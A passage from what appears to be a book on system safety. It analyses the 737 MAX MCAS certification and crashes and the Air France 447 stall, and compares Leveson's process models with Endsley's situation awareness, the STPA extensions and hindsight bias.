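### The regulator's outdated picture

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

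MCAS originally worked only at fairly high speeds. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment and kept the "major" rating. On 30 March, within hours of senior managers approving the new design, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee reports that Boeing told the FAA that MCAS worked only "WAY outside" normal flying conditions. At best, this was true when the sensor readings were accurate, since a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb.

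The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from several countries' aviation authorities and NASA, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. The report found that FAA technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents what signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, so nobody could easily see the implications. The panel believed that fully informed staff would probably have required a special review, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that the pilots move with the column.

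Boeing denies hiding anything. Its lawyers told the House committee that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and had called it new. This is compatible with the panel's findings, because the FAA could have known that MCAS existed without having an accurate model of what it did. The FAA also bears some responsibility. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel criticised the agency's "limited involvement" in overseeing MCAS.

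### After the first crash

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA tried to correct the pilots' model and left the software unchanged for the time being.

- **6 November 2018.** Boeing issued a bulletin for pilots that did not mention MCAS.
- **7 November.** The FAA issued an emergency directive, which also omitted the name. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.
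- **10 November.** Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines.
- **30 January 2019.** Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training manuals were still valid.

The FAA also estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Good Morning America reports that the analysis allowed for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years. At a steady rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents would have been about 11%, and probably lower because the fleet was still far from its expected size. A second crash so soon suggests that the true risk was higher than the estimate, though it does not disprove it. Even the estimated risk made relying on a bulletin hard to defend.

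The Ethiopian crew flew with these instructions in force. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the airline sent the instructions to pilots electronically and did not check that anyone had read or understood them. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after the second activation. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabilizer while the aircraft was still set to fly nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column.

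About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short electric corrections, so someone had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft went into its final dive. The crew had followed the first part of the directive but not the instruction to leave the switches off, perhaps because electric control was the easiest way to raise the nose.

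### Where the investigators disagree

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blames MCAS alone. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) quotes the Ethiopian report's conclusion that repeated nose-down commands put the aircraft in an "unrecoverable" dive. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, and the US NTSB accept that MCAS had a central role but think the Ethiopian report neglects the crew's role. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the report.

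The French objections mainly concern the period before MCAS first activated. The BEA considers that the report does not properly analyse the crew's actions in relation to their training, experience and the airline's organisation. According to FlightGlobal, the emergency procedure called for the crew to disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle and set a fixed pitch and engine power, but the captain left the autothrottle on and tried to engage the autopilot too early. The BEA suggests that stress may explain this, and that the first officer, who had about 300 flying hours, seems to have been "overwhelmed". AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* reports that the BEA wanted five crew-related factors added, including the failure to apply the stall recovery procedure.

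The difference matters because the aircraft could keep accelerating with the autothrottle still on. Higher speed increases the force that a badly set stabilizer exerts, which makes the aircraft harder to control. Excessive speed also made the slow response in Boeing's 2012 test catastrophic.

The Ethiopian state owns the airline, which may have made the state's investigators reluctant to criticise the airline's training. The NTSB represents the country that built the aircraft, but it had already criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so it was not simply defending the manufacturer. The American and French additions seem justified, but they do not weaken the case against the design. Boeing's hazard rating depended on crews like this one responding well, so evidence that the crew responded badly is also evidence that the rating was wrong.

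The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report traces the fault to electrical problems that had existed since the aircraft was built. The NTSB (2023) rejects this and concludes that a foreign object, most likely a bird, hit the sensor and broke off its vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow. The sudden jump in the reading just after takeoff fits a broken vane well, though an electrical failure could also be sudden. The cause affects how to prevent sensor failures, since a production fault calls for inspecting other aircraft, while a bird can hit any of them. It matters less for MCAS, which would have acted on the false reading either way.

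### How the redesign changed MCAS

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. The FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues that the redesign had to resolve. Boeing describes three changes to the software:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- It can never move the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot override it with the control column.

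The first change lets MCAS treat the angle of attack as unknown. MCAS cannot determine which sensor is wrong, but it can stay off when the two sensors disagree. If each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, the old software would act on a false reading that often, and the new software would do so on one flight in 10 billion, assuming the faults are independent. They may not be, since ice or a maintenance error could affect both sensors at once.

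The second change makes MCAS record that it has already acted. The limit on movement restricts what MCAS can do when its model is wrong, which is useful when both sensors fail together, but it does not make the model more accurate.

These changes would very probably have prevented both accidents, since the sensors disagreed on both flights. They would not have corrected Boeing's model of the pilots, which it also used for other systems and aircraft. Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough to prevent the Ethiopian accident. A better-informed FAA might have demanded a safer design, but it might also have accepted the "major" rating, because its own guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The layers influenced one another, but correcting one would not necessarily have corrected the next.

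The NTSB's recommendations therefore went beyond MCAS. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all large airliners to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked for proven methods of testing such assumptions. The FAA and the industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

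## Why did the crew of Air France 447 not recognise the stall?

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in control. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it stayed stalled until it hit the sea. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but no pilot mentions it on the cockpit recording.

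The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) starts from a principle close to Leveson's, that people act on their mental representation of a situation, not on the situation itself. The flight recorders show what the pilots did and said, but what they believed can only be inferred.

### Stalls, angle of attack and airspeed

A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too large. It loses lift, and its drag rises sharply. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle, even if the aircraft is already falling.

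The angle of attack differs from pitch, which is the angle of the nose above the horizon. In the last moments of flight 447, the nose pointed 16° above the horizon while the aircraft moved forward at 107 knots and fell at almost the same speed. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45°, which gives an angle of attack of roughly 60° in still air. The pitch display alone would have looked like that of a steep climb.

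Pilots usually judge how close they are to a stall from their airspeed. The A330 measures airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice crystals block a tube, the measured pressure drops and the indicated speed falls, although the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

### From the autopilot disconnecting to the sea

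The captain left for a planned rest at about 2:02 UTC. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, had about 2,900 flying hours, 800 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat, who was monitoring, had about 6,500 hours, including 4,500 on the type. The table covers the last four and a half minutes of the flight.

| Time | Actual state | Displays and warnings | What the pilots said, and what it suggests |
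|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 to 2:10:16 | Near 35,000 feet at about 275 knots, rolling to the right. The flying pilot starts to raise the nose. | The left speed display drops to 60 knots. The autopilot disconnects, and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly. | "We've lost the speeds." Both pilots know that the speed readings are wrong. |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:50 | Climbing, at up to 7,000 feet a minute, and losing speed | Messages report the loss of automatic systems. The left speed display is correct again from 2:10:36. | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and asks for a descent. The flying pilot agrees but keeps climbing. |
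| 2:10:51 to 2:11:42 | Stalls near 38,000 feet and begins to fall | The stall warning sounds continuously. All three speed displays are correct from about 2:11:06. | Nobody mentions a stall. Near the end, the flying pilot has "the impression we have speed". |
| From 2:11:45 | At about 35,000 feet, falling 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40° | The speed readings disappear and the stall warning stops. | "We have no valid indications." The pilots no longer trust the instruments. |
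| 2:12:17 onwards | Still stalled, with the nose lower at times | The speeds and the stall warning come and go. | At 2:13:32, the flying pilot says they will reach 10,000 feet. He knows they are falling. |
| 2:14:17 to 2:14:28 | Hits the sea, nose up | The ground warning sounds: "sink rate", then "pull up". | |

The pilots' process model was partly right at several points. They knew within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the monitoring pilot soon knew that they were climbing. They did not connect these facts with a stall.

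### What the automation left out

The flight control computers correctly detected the airspeed fault caused by the blocked probes almost at once. They had a check designed for this fault, which would trigger if the airspeed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in a second. The computers rejected the speeds and switched to different flight control rules, and the autopilot and autothrust then disconnected.

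The computers had detected that the speeds were unreliable, but no message reported this. The cockpit's central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and autothrust. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked a measurement of the valve's position, whereas here the pilots had to work out a problem the computers had already detected. The display also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

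Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots had to switch off the automatic systems, set a fixed pitch and thrust from memory, and then look up more exact values. The crew never called for it. Their simulator exercise a few months earlier had presented the fault without any of the messages that appeared during the flight, so the long list may have looked like a more complicated failure.

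The handover also left two traps:

- **Thrust.** The crew had just selected a slower speed, so the autothrust had reduced engine power below the level needed for steady flight. When it disconnected, power stayed locked at that value until the flying pilot raised it 18 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.
- **Altitude.** The computers correct the measured altitude using the airspeed. When the speed readings dropped, the displayed altitude fell by about 300 feet and the displays showed a descent. The flying pilot may have raised the nose partly to regain height that he had not lost.

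A useful description of the aircraft's state could have consisted of two facts: it had been flying level with its nose about 2.5° up, and only the speed readings had failed. In a simulation, the BEA found that without pilot input the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

### Fifty-four seconds of warning

With hindsight, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" seems impossible to misunderstand. However, the pilots had several reasons to doubt or overlook it.

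Two brief stall warnings sounded just after the autopilot disconnected. Each lasted less than a second, and the monitoring pilot responded with "What is that?" The warnings were genuine, because the flying pilot's nose-up inputs had increased the angle of attack. They should have lasted longer, but the angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound). The false low speeds probably raised this threshold to about 10° and cut the warnings off. Many crews in similar incidents had also thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation.

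The change in flight control rules, or "control laws", may have added to the crew's doubt. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law, which took over when the airspeed readings failed, lacks this protection. The monitoring pilot read out the change, but the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant, which would be a form of mode confusion. He also got little warning through the stick, because the A330 in alternate law can slow down and stall without the increasing pull that older aircraft require.

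The flight director probably misled him too. Its two green bars on the main display show which way to steer to follow a chosen path. The bars vanished when the computers had too few valid speeds and returned automatically when the speeds agreed again. Before the fault they were set to hold the cruising altitude, but for most of the 54 seconds they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, so following them meant keeping the nose up. The BEA thinks the flying pilot was probably trying to follow the bars, since his pitch stayed close to them, although he may have been holding a remembered pitch value instead.

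Other cues suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. An arrow on the speed display predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes. When a probe cleared, the indicated speed jumped, and the calculation treated this as acceleration even though the aircraft was slowing down. The aircraft was also shaking. On the A330 this buffet occurs only near a stall, but the pilots' theoretical training had also linked it to excessive speed. The flying pilot later cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which makes sense only if he feared going too fast.

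For a time, the pilot had feedback that could have corrected his process model. From about 2:11:06, all three speed displays showed 185 knots, some 90 knots below cruising speed. But the pilots had seen these displays fail a minute earlier and received no message about which readings had become reliable again, so they had reason to reject the correct ones.

The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, the quantity that triggers the stall warning. A red and black strip normally marks the stall speed in alternate law, but it disappears when the computers reject the speeds. The only specific sign of a stall was therefore a sound, and it competed with an altitude alarm that had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. People with a heavy visual workload often fail to notice sounds. An angle-of-attack display would probably have helped during these 54 seconds, though not necessarily later,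 when the computers were rejecting the angle readings too.

### The warning that reversed its meaning

The stall warning stopped about three seconds after the captain returned, when the stall was at its worst. The software rejects the angle-of-attack readings if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because a weak airflow may not position the sensors correctly, which could cause false warnings. Without a valid reading, the stall warning cannot sound.

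The designers' reasoning fits an aircraft that is barely moving, but Flight 447 was moving fast, mostly downwards. Its probes face forward, so they measured very little pressure when the air came steeply from below. The software therefore treated the deeply stalled aircraft as if it had almost no airflow. The table shows the effect of lowering the nose in this state.

| State of the aircraft | Measured speed | Angle-of-attack readings | Stall warning |
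|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply stalled, nose held up | Below 60 knots | Rejected | Silent |
| Still stalled, nose lowered somewhat | Above 60 knots | Accepted, above the threshold | Sounds |
| Recovered | Normal | Accepted, below the threshold | Silent |

The absence of a stall warning could therefore mean that the angle of attack was safe or that it was unknown. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* faced a similar ambiguity when nobody reported that the doors were open. The effect was worse on flight 447 because lowering the nose, which was the right action, brought the warning back. A pilot would have had to keep lowering it while the warning sounded, until the angle was safe and the warning stopped.

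Soon after 2:12:17, the flying pilot lowered the nose and the stall warning returned. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which increased the angle of attack, reduced the measured speeds and silenced the warning. The recordings do not show whether he thought that lowering the nose was causing the stall, but the timing of the warnings fitted that belief.

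The stall warning had worked normally for 54 seconds before the reversal, so the reversal does not explain how the aircraft got into the stall. The BEA considers that by the time the warning stopped, recovery was doubtful and would have needed a very determined crew that understood the situation. The reversal probably did the most harm to the captain's understanding. He had missed the climb, and he returned to the cockpit to find the nose up, the engines at high power, the altitude close to where he had left it, and a stall warning that kept stopping and starting.

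### Startle, training, design or teamwork

The four main explanations of the crew's behaviour overlap, but each accounts best for a different part of the accident.

Startle best explains the first few seconds. The autopilot disconnected at night, in turbulence, while the flying pilot was already worried about the weather. Surprise could explain his large first inputs, but the BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept the nose up. Its suggestions include his earlier wish to climb above the clouds and his concentration on keeping the wings level.

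Training helps explain why the pilots did not respond correctly to the warning. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. The stall procedure for takeoff called for full thrust and a pitch of 12.5°. The flying pilot applied full thrust, held the nose high and asked, "I'm in TOGA, right?", meaning the maximum thrust setting.

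The pilot flying may have recognised the stall warning and followed a rule meant for low altitude, where the engines have power to spare. In that case, his control algorithm would have been flawed as well as his process model. But his later decision to reduce thrust is more consistent with a fear of excessive speed. The BEA concludes that he mixed the responses to stall and overspeed. It is unclear whether accurate information would have changed his actions, because he had never practised handling a stall at that altitude.

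The aircraft's design made the diagnosis hard for almost any crew. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure from memory, and four had not identified the problem. All 13 crews kept control, however, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The AF447 crew's failure to diagnose the fault was therefore not unusual, but their sustained climb was.

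In another incident in 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the airline TAM pulled the nose up after the probes iced over, and the stall warning sounded several times. They pushed the nose down each time, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet. This suggests that a crew could make a similar first mistake and still recover if it acted on the warning.

Because of poor teamwork, the monitoring pilot's better information did not correct the flying pilot's actions. The monitoring pilot told his colleague to descend, and the nose came down somewhat, but he went back to the messages and then to calling the captain without checking that the climb had stopped. The A330's two control sticks are at the pilots' sides and do not move together, so he could not easily see that the flying pilot was still pulling back. At 2:11:37 he took over control, but the flying pilot took it back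 almost immediately, and neither announced the change.

The monitoring pilot was at first right about the climb but wrong about his colleague's inputs. Treating the crew as a single controller with one process model would hide such differences between the pilots' beliefs. People often describe this kind of confusion as a loss of situation awareness, but the term does not specify whose belief was wrong or what it was about.

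### The companies' model and the French courts

Airbus, Air France and the regulators had a model of the pilots too. They expected a crew that lost its airspeed to control the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and use the procedure. The classification of the fault as "major" depended on this expectation. Earlier incidents had ended safely, so the industry concluded that the procedure kept the risk low, although crews were hardly using it. Airbus and Air France were already replacing the probes with a newer type, and the first aircraft received them on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

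French courts have disagreed about whether mistakes by Air France and Airbus caused the deaths. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (Estado de Minas, 2025) reports that the judges found carelessness and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that the acquittal covered only the criminal charges and that the companies remained civilly liable.

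Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but changed their position for the appeal, which the court heard between September and December 2025. They argued that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the probe failures and that Air France had not trained its crews to deal with them. The companies blamed the pilots.

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had ignored "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both said they would appeal and that Airbus intended to go to France's highest court.

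The conviction goes further than the BEA, which does not assign blame and lists the crew's inputs among the events that led to the crash. The 13 earlier incidents gave the companies evidence that pilots were not using the procedure on which the safety case relied, which makes the crew's confusion foreseeable. But all 13 crews kept control, so the companies can argue that the climb was not foreseeable. The first argument seems stronger, because a safety case that depends on a procedure is wrong if crews do not follow it, even before an accident.

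## How does a process model differ from situation awareness?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, might say that the pilots of Air France 447 lost situation awareness. The term came largely from people who operate complex systems, such as fighter pilots, and it covers much of the same ground as a human controller's process model. But situation awareness usually refers to how well a person understands a situation, while a process model consists of specific things a controller takes to be true, which an analyst can check one by one. AI researchers use "situational awareness" to mean an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

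### Endsley's three levels

The most widely used theory of situation awareness is by the engineer Mica Endsley. In *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995), she argues that it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

Endsley uses "mental model" more narrowly than Leveson does. For Endsley, it is long-term knowledge of how a kind of system works, which people use to understand the current situation. Knowing that an unheated house cools by about a degree an hour is part of the mental model, while knowing that the house is at 6 °C tonight is part of situation awareness. Leveson's process model includes both kinds of knowledge.

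Jones and Endsley (1996) used the levels to classify errors in incident reports that people in aviation sent to a confidential US reporting system. The table shows their results alongside the example of a householder whose heater has gone out.

| Level | What the householder has to do | Typical failures | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Notice that the display shows 6 °C | The information is missing, hard to make out, misread or forgotten, or the person does not look at it | About 76% |
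| Comprehension | Realise that the heater is out and the pipes are at risk | The person has no suitable mental model, uses the wrong one, or relies on a default value | About 20% |
| Projection | Expect the pipes to freeze before morning | The person has a poor mental model or extends the current trend too far | About 3% |

In about a third of all the errors, the largest single group, the information was available but the person did not monitor it. The shares probably understate the other two levels, because people can easily report that they missed a reading but may never learn that they misunderstood one. The shares alone may therefore not justify designers concentrating on displays and attention.

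A wrong mental model affects where people look. The Asiana pilot's false belief about the autothrottle, for example, may have led him to check his airspeed less. An analyst could count this as a failure of perception even though it began with a misunderstanding of the automation.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). For example, while an air traffic controller handles simulated traffic, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict and blanks the screens. The controller then answers questions such as where each aircraft is, which ones have left their assigned altitude, and which pair will soon be too close together. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record and restarts the traffic.

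An accident investigator can only infer what a pilot believed, but SAGAT records a person's belief while they hold it and compares it with a known truth. Critics have worried that the freezes disrupt the task and that the questions mainly test memory. A controller who knows where to find an altitude on the screen may not remember the number, and SAGAT would score this as ignorance. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on and includes the speed of the answers in the measure.

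In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) compared the two methods across many studies. She concluded that SAGAT was sensitive and predicted performance, and that the freezes were not a serious problem. Since she invented SAGAT, it matters whether other researchers get similar results.

Bakdash (2021) found a much weaker link. This meta-analysis combined 678 effects from 77 papers, which used ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, so in a simple linear model, situation awareness scores would account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual effect was −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better scores may perform slightly worse. None of the ten measures had an average effect much above what psychologists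 call medium. Bakdash concludes that improving situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

Leveson's distinction between the process model and the control algorithm offers one explanation. A person can know what is happening and still follow a bad rule, or can hold a false belief that doesn't affect the right action. A general test also averages over many facts, although only a few of them may determine whether a particular command is safe. A train door operator who knows the outside temperature but not whether someone is in the doorway could score well and still close the door on that person. If this explanation is right, questions restricted to the variables in a context table should predict unsafe actions better than general questions do. This would be fairly easy to test, since SAGAT already lets the experimenter choose the questions.

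### What an engineer can do with each idea

Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that systems under test often have to maintain or improve situation awareness, though there is no single standard way to measure it. According to Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, researchers have also applied the concept to training, error analysis and design. The table compares situation awareness with the process model.

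| Question | Situation awareness | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have one? | In Endsley's theory, a person or a team | Any controller, including software and organisations |
| Does it cover how things change? | Yes, through projection, but the knowledge behind the projection belongs to a separate mental model | Yes, the model contains the ways the process can change |
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes in people, though researchers disagree about how well | Engineers can read the values in a conventional program, but STAMP has no method of its own for measuring people's beliefs |
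| Is it a cause or a condition? | A condition of the person, which can be better or worse | Also a condition, but a particular false value can help cause a particular unsafe action |
| What does an engineer do with it? | Compares displays, training programmes or crews | Works out which facts a controller needs and which feedback must supply them |

The last two differences matter most in practice. A designer can do almost nothing with the finding that "the crew had poor situation awareness", but can respond to "the crew believed the relief valve was shut" by adding a sensor to the valve. The process model is also easier to apply before an accident, because an analyst can list its variables without having any operators to test.

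Situation awareness can be just as specific if researchers compare it with the right benchmark. Charles Billings of Ohio State University did this in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). He used three kinds of awareness distinguished by another speaker, Richard Pew. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best an observer could achieve with the information available, and actual awareness is what a person has.

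Both gaps occurred at Three Mile Island. The operators' attainable awareness of the relief valve fell short of the ideal because nothing measured its position. Their actual awareness of the emergency water valves fell short of the attainable because an operator overlooked a panel light. Billings treats a gap between the ideal and the attainable as a design problem, because the information is missing or not in a usable form. If expert operators consistently fall short of what is attainable, he looks for poorly presented information or poor training. Engineers using STPA similarly distinguish missing feedback from feedback that a controller misreads or ignores.

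### The folk model dispute

Billings nevertheless argued that situation awareness is an abstraction that nobody can measure or properly use to explain an error. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed a broader criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because they trust it too much, but they also applied the criticism to situation awareness. A folk model, in their sense, replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. No evidence could prove it false, and people readily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover.

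Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2008) replied that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. Researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can compare a person's beliefs with the true state of the world. It also differs from performance, since someone can diagnose a situation correctly and then choose the wrong action.

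This reply works well for SAGAT, in which an answer can be wrong, but less well for ratings. In Garland and Endsley's volume, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag reported on a study in which 238 F-15 fighter pilots rated each other's situation awareness and general ability. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.98, so the pilots hardly distinguished between them.

Bell and Waag then had 40 of these pilots fly simulated air combat. Two retired fighter pilots, who had not seen the ratings, watched the fights and scored each pilot's situation awareness. These scores correlated at 0.56 with the earlier ratings. This suggests the ratings reflected some real skill, but the observers were judging how well the pilots fought, so the result does not separate awareness from performance either.

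Gary Reid, a US Air Force researcher, defended the concept on practical grounds at the same conference. He thought such a construct should be judged by its usefulness, because it is neither correct nor incorrect. He also proposed that a good measure shows differences where they should exist and nowhere else. By that standard, the pilots' ratings of each other look poor because they did not separate two supposedly different qualities. Accident reports have a further problem, because nobody asked the crew during the flight what they believed.

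Neville Stanton and colleagues (2006) accept the concept but do not confine it to individual people. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, different parts of the knowledge needed for a task are spread across people and equipment. These parts need to be compatible but not identical, because each person or device has its own job. A captain does not need to know everything the engineer knows, as long as the right facts reach the captain in time.

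This is close to STAMP's hierarchy, in which every controller has its own process model. It also describes Boeing fairly well, since some employees knew more about MCAS than the chief project engineer who approved it. STAMP adds the question of who needed each fact to do their job. Without that question, an investigator might find that the company as a whole had the knowledge and miss that the person making the decision lacked it.

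### Is "process model" a folk model too?

"Flawed process model" can be as uninformative as "loss of situation awareness". An investigator who says only that an operator acted wrongly because of a flawed process model has just replaced "operator error" with another label. The term is informative when the analyst names the variable, its believed value, its true value and the reason for the difference. Leveson's methods push analysts to give these details, but the term can be used without them.

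Evidence can disprove some claims about process models. For software, engineers can often check or reconstruct the stored value, as with Schiaparelli's attitude estimate. Claims about people are harder to test. An analyst who thinks a misleading light caused an error can put other operators in a simulator with a better light and see whether they make the same error. If they do, the original claim becomes less plausible. However, the test can't establish with certainty what the first crew believed, and an analyst who can attribute any belief to them may be able to explain anything they did. This raises the problem of circular explanation, which affects both process models and situation awareness.

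The charge of overextension seems the most serious for STAMP. A thermostat's stored temperature and a pilot's belief are reasonably clear examples of process models. A legislature's process model of an industry is much less clear, because its members disagree and may vote for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about safety. Analysts can reduce the problem by attributing beliefs to particular people or documents, as the House committee did when it established what Boeing's chief project engineer knew.

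### Adding human psychology to STPA

Endsley's theory includes the limits of attention and the effects of workload and stress, which a basic STPA control loop leaves out. Two master's theses at MIT tried to fill this gap.

Cameron Thornberry's *Extending the Human-Controller Methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014) added two kinds of cause. One is a failure to detect or correctly interpret feedback. The other is a design that makes an unsafe action seem available or natural, such as two identical switches side by side with very different effects. Thornberry also organised the analysis around the process states that make a command safe or unsafe, so an analyst can ask how a person might miss or misinterpret each one.

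Thornberry applied the extended method to a procedure that lets an aircraft over the ocean climb or descend through another aircraft's altitude at closer spacing than usual. Another team had already analysed the procedure with STPA, and he found further causes and some new unsafe control actions. This is weak evidence for the extension, since a second analysis by any method might have done the same.

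Megan France's *Engineering for Humans* (2017) has a simpler structure, which she developed with John Thomas. For each unsafe control action, the analyst asks how the person chose the action, what the person believed, and how the person came to believe it. The beliefs can be about the state of the process, how the process behaves, or the environment. In France's main example, a car that parks itself, a driver might know that the system is steering (state), wrongly expect it to brake as well (behaviour), and fail to notice a low wall (environment).

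The question of how beliefs form covers training, manuals and past experience as well as current feedback. For the 737 MAX, an analyst would ask what the manual and earlier flights had taught pilots to expect when the stabilizer moved, and would find the missing description of MCAS without waiting for a crew to become confused.

Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, tried this extension outside MIT, on an aircraft of the German Aerospace Center. He listed the variables in the mental model of the safety pilot, one of the aircraft's human controllers, and worked out which flaws in that model could lead to five unsafe control actions around launch. The analysis produced recommendations for design, operation and training. It is evidence that someone other than the developers can apply the method, but one student's analysis of one aircraft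 does not establish whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA would.

A list of possible flaws does not show which ones real operators will have. Researchers could use France's questions to predict which variables a crew would get wrong in a simulator, then test the predictions with SAGAT by freezing the simulation when they expect those errors and asking the crew about the variables. If crews mostly held the predicted false beliefs and then acted on them, this would support the process model much more strongly than another list of scenarios.

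## Is a flawed model an explanation of an accident or a judgement made afterwards?

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson claims that accidents "most often" result from a mismatch between a controller's process model and the real state of the process. She makes this claim particularly about component interaction accidents, in which every part works as its designers intended but the parts together create a hazard. She gives no count and cites no study. Elsewhere in the book she says only that incorrect process models can usually explain such accidents. This is a weaker claim, because an explanation may fit the facts of an accident and still be untrue.

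The claim is also easier to satisfy because Leveson counts incomplete models as mismatches and considers them the most common kind. By that standard, almost any program has a flawed model if its designers overlooked a situation, as the designers of the English reactor computer did. In her 2026 paper, Leveson does not say whether flawed models cause more accidents than flawed decision-making.

To test the claim, researchers would have to choose a set of accidents without knowing their causes and agree beforehand on what counts as a flawed model. They would also need to know how often controllers have flawed models when nothing goes wrong. Leveson reports no such study.

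### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which affects their judgement. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of the psychological research, defines the bias as believing that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. In its example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president, but after the election remembers giving him at least an 80% chance.

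The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible endings. He told some readers that one of these endings had happened, and varied the ending between groups. On the whole, readers rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it was the real one, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

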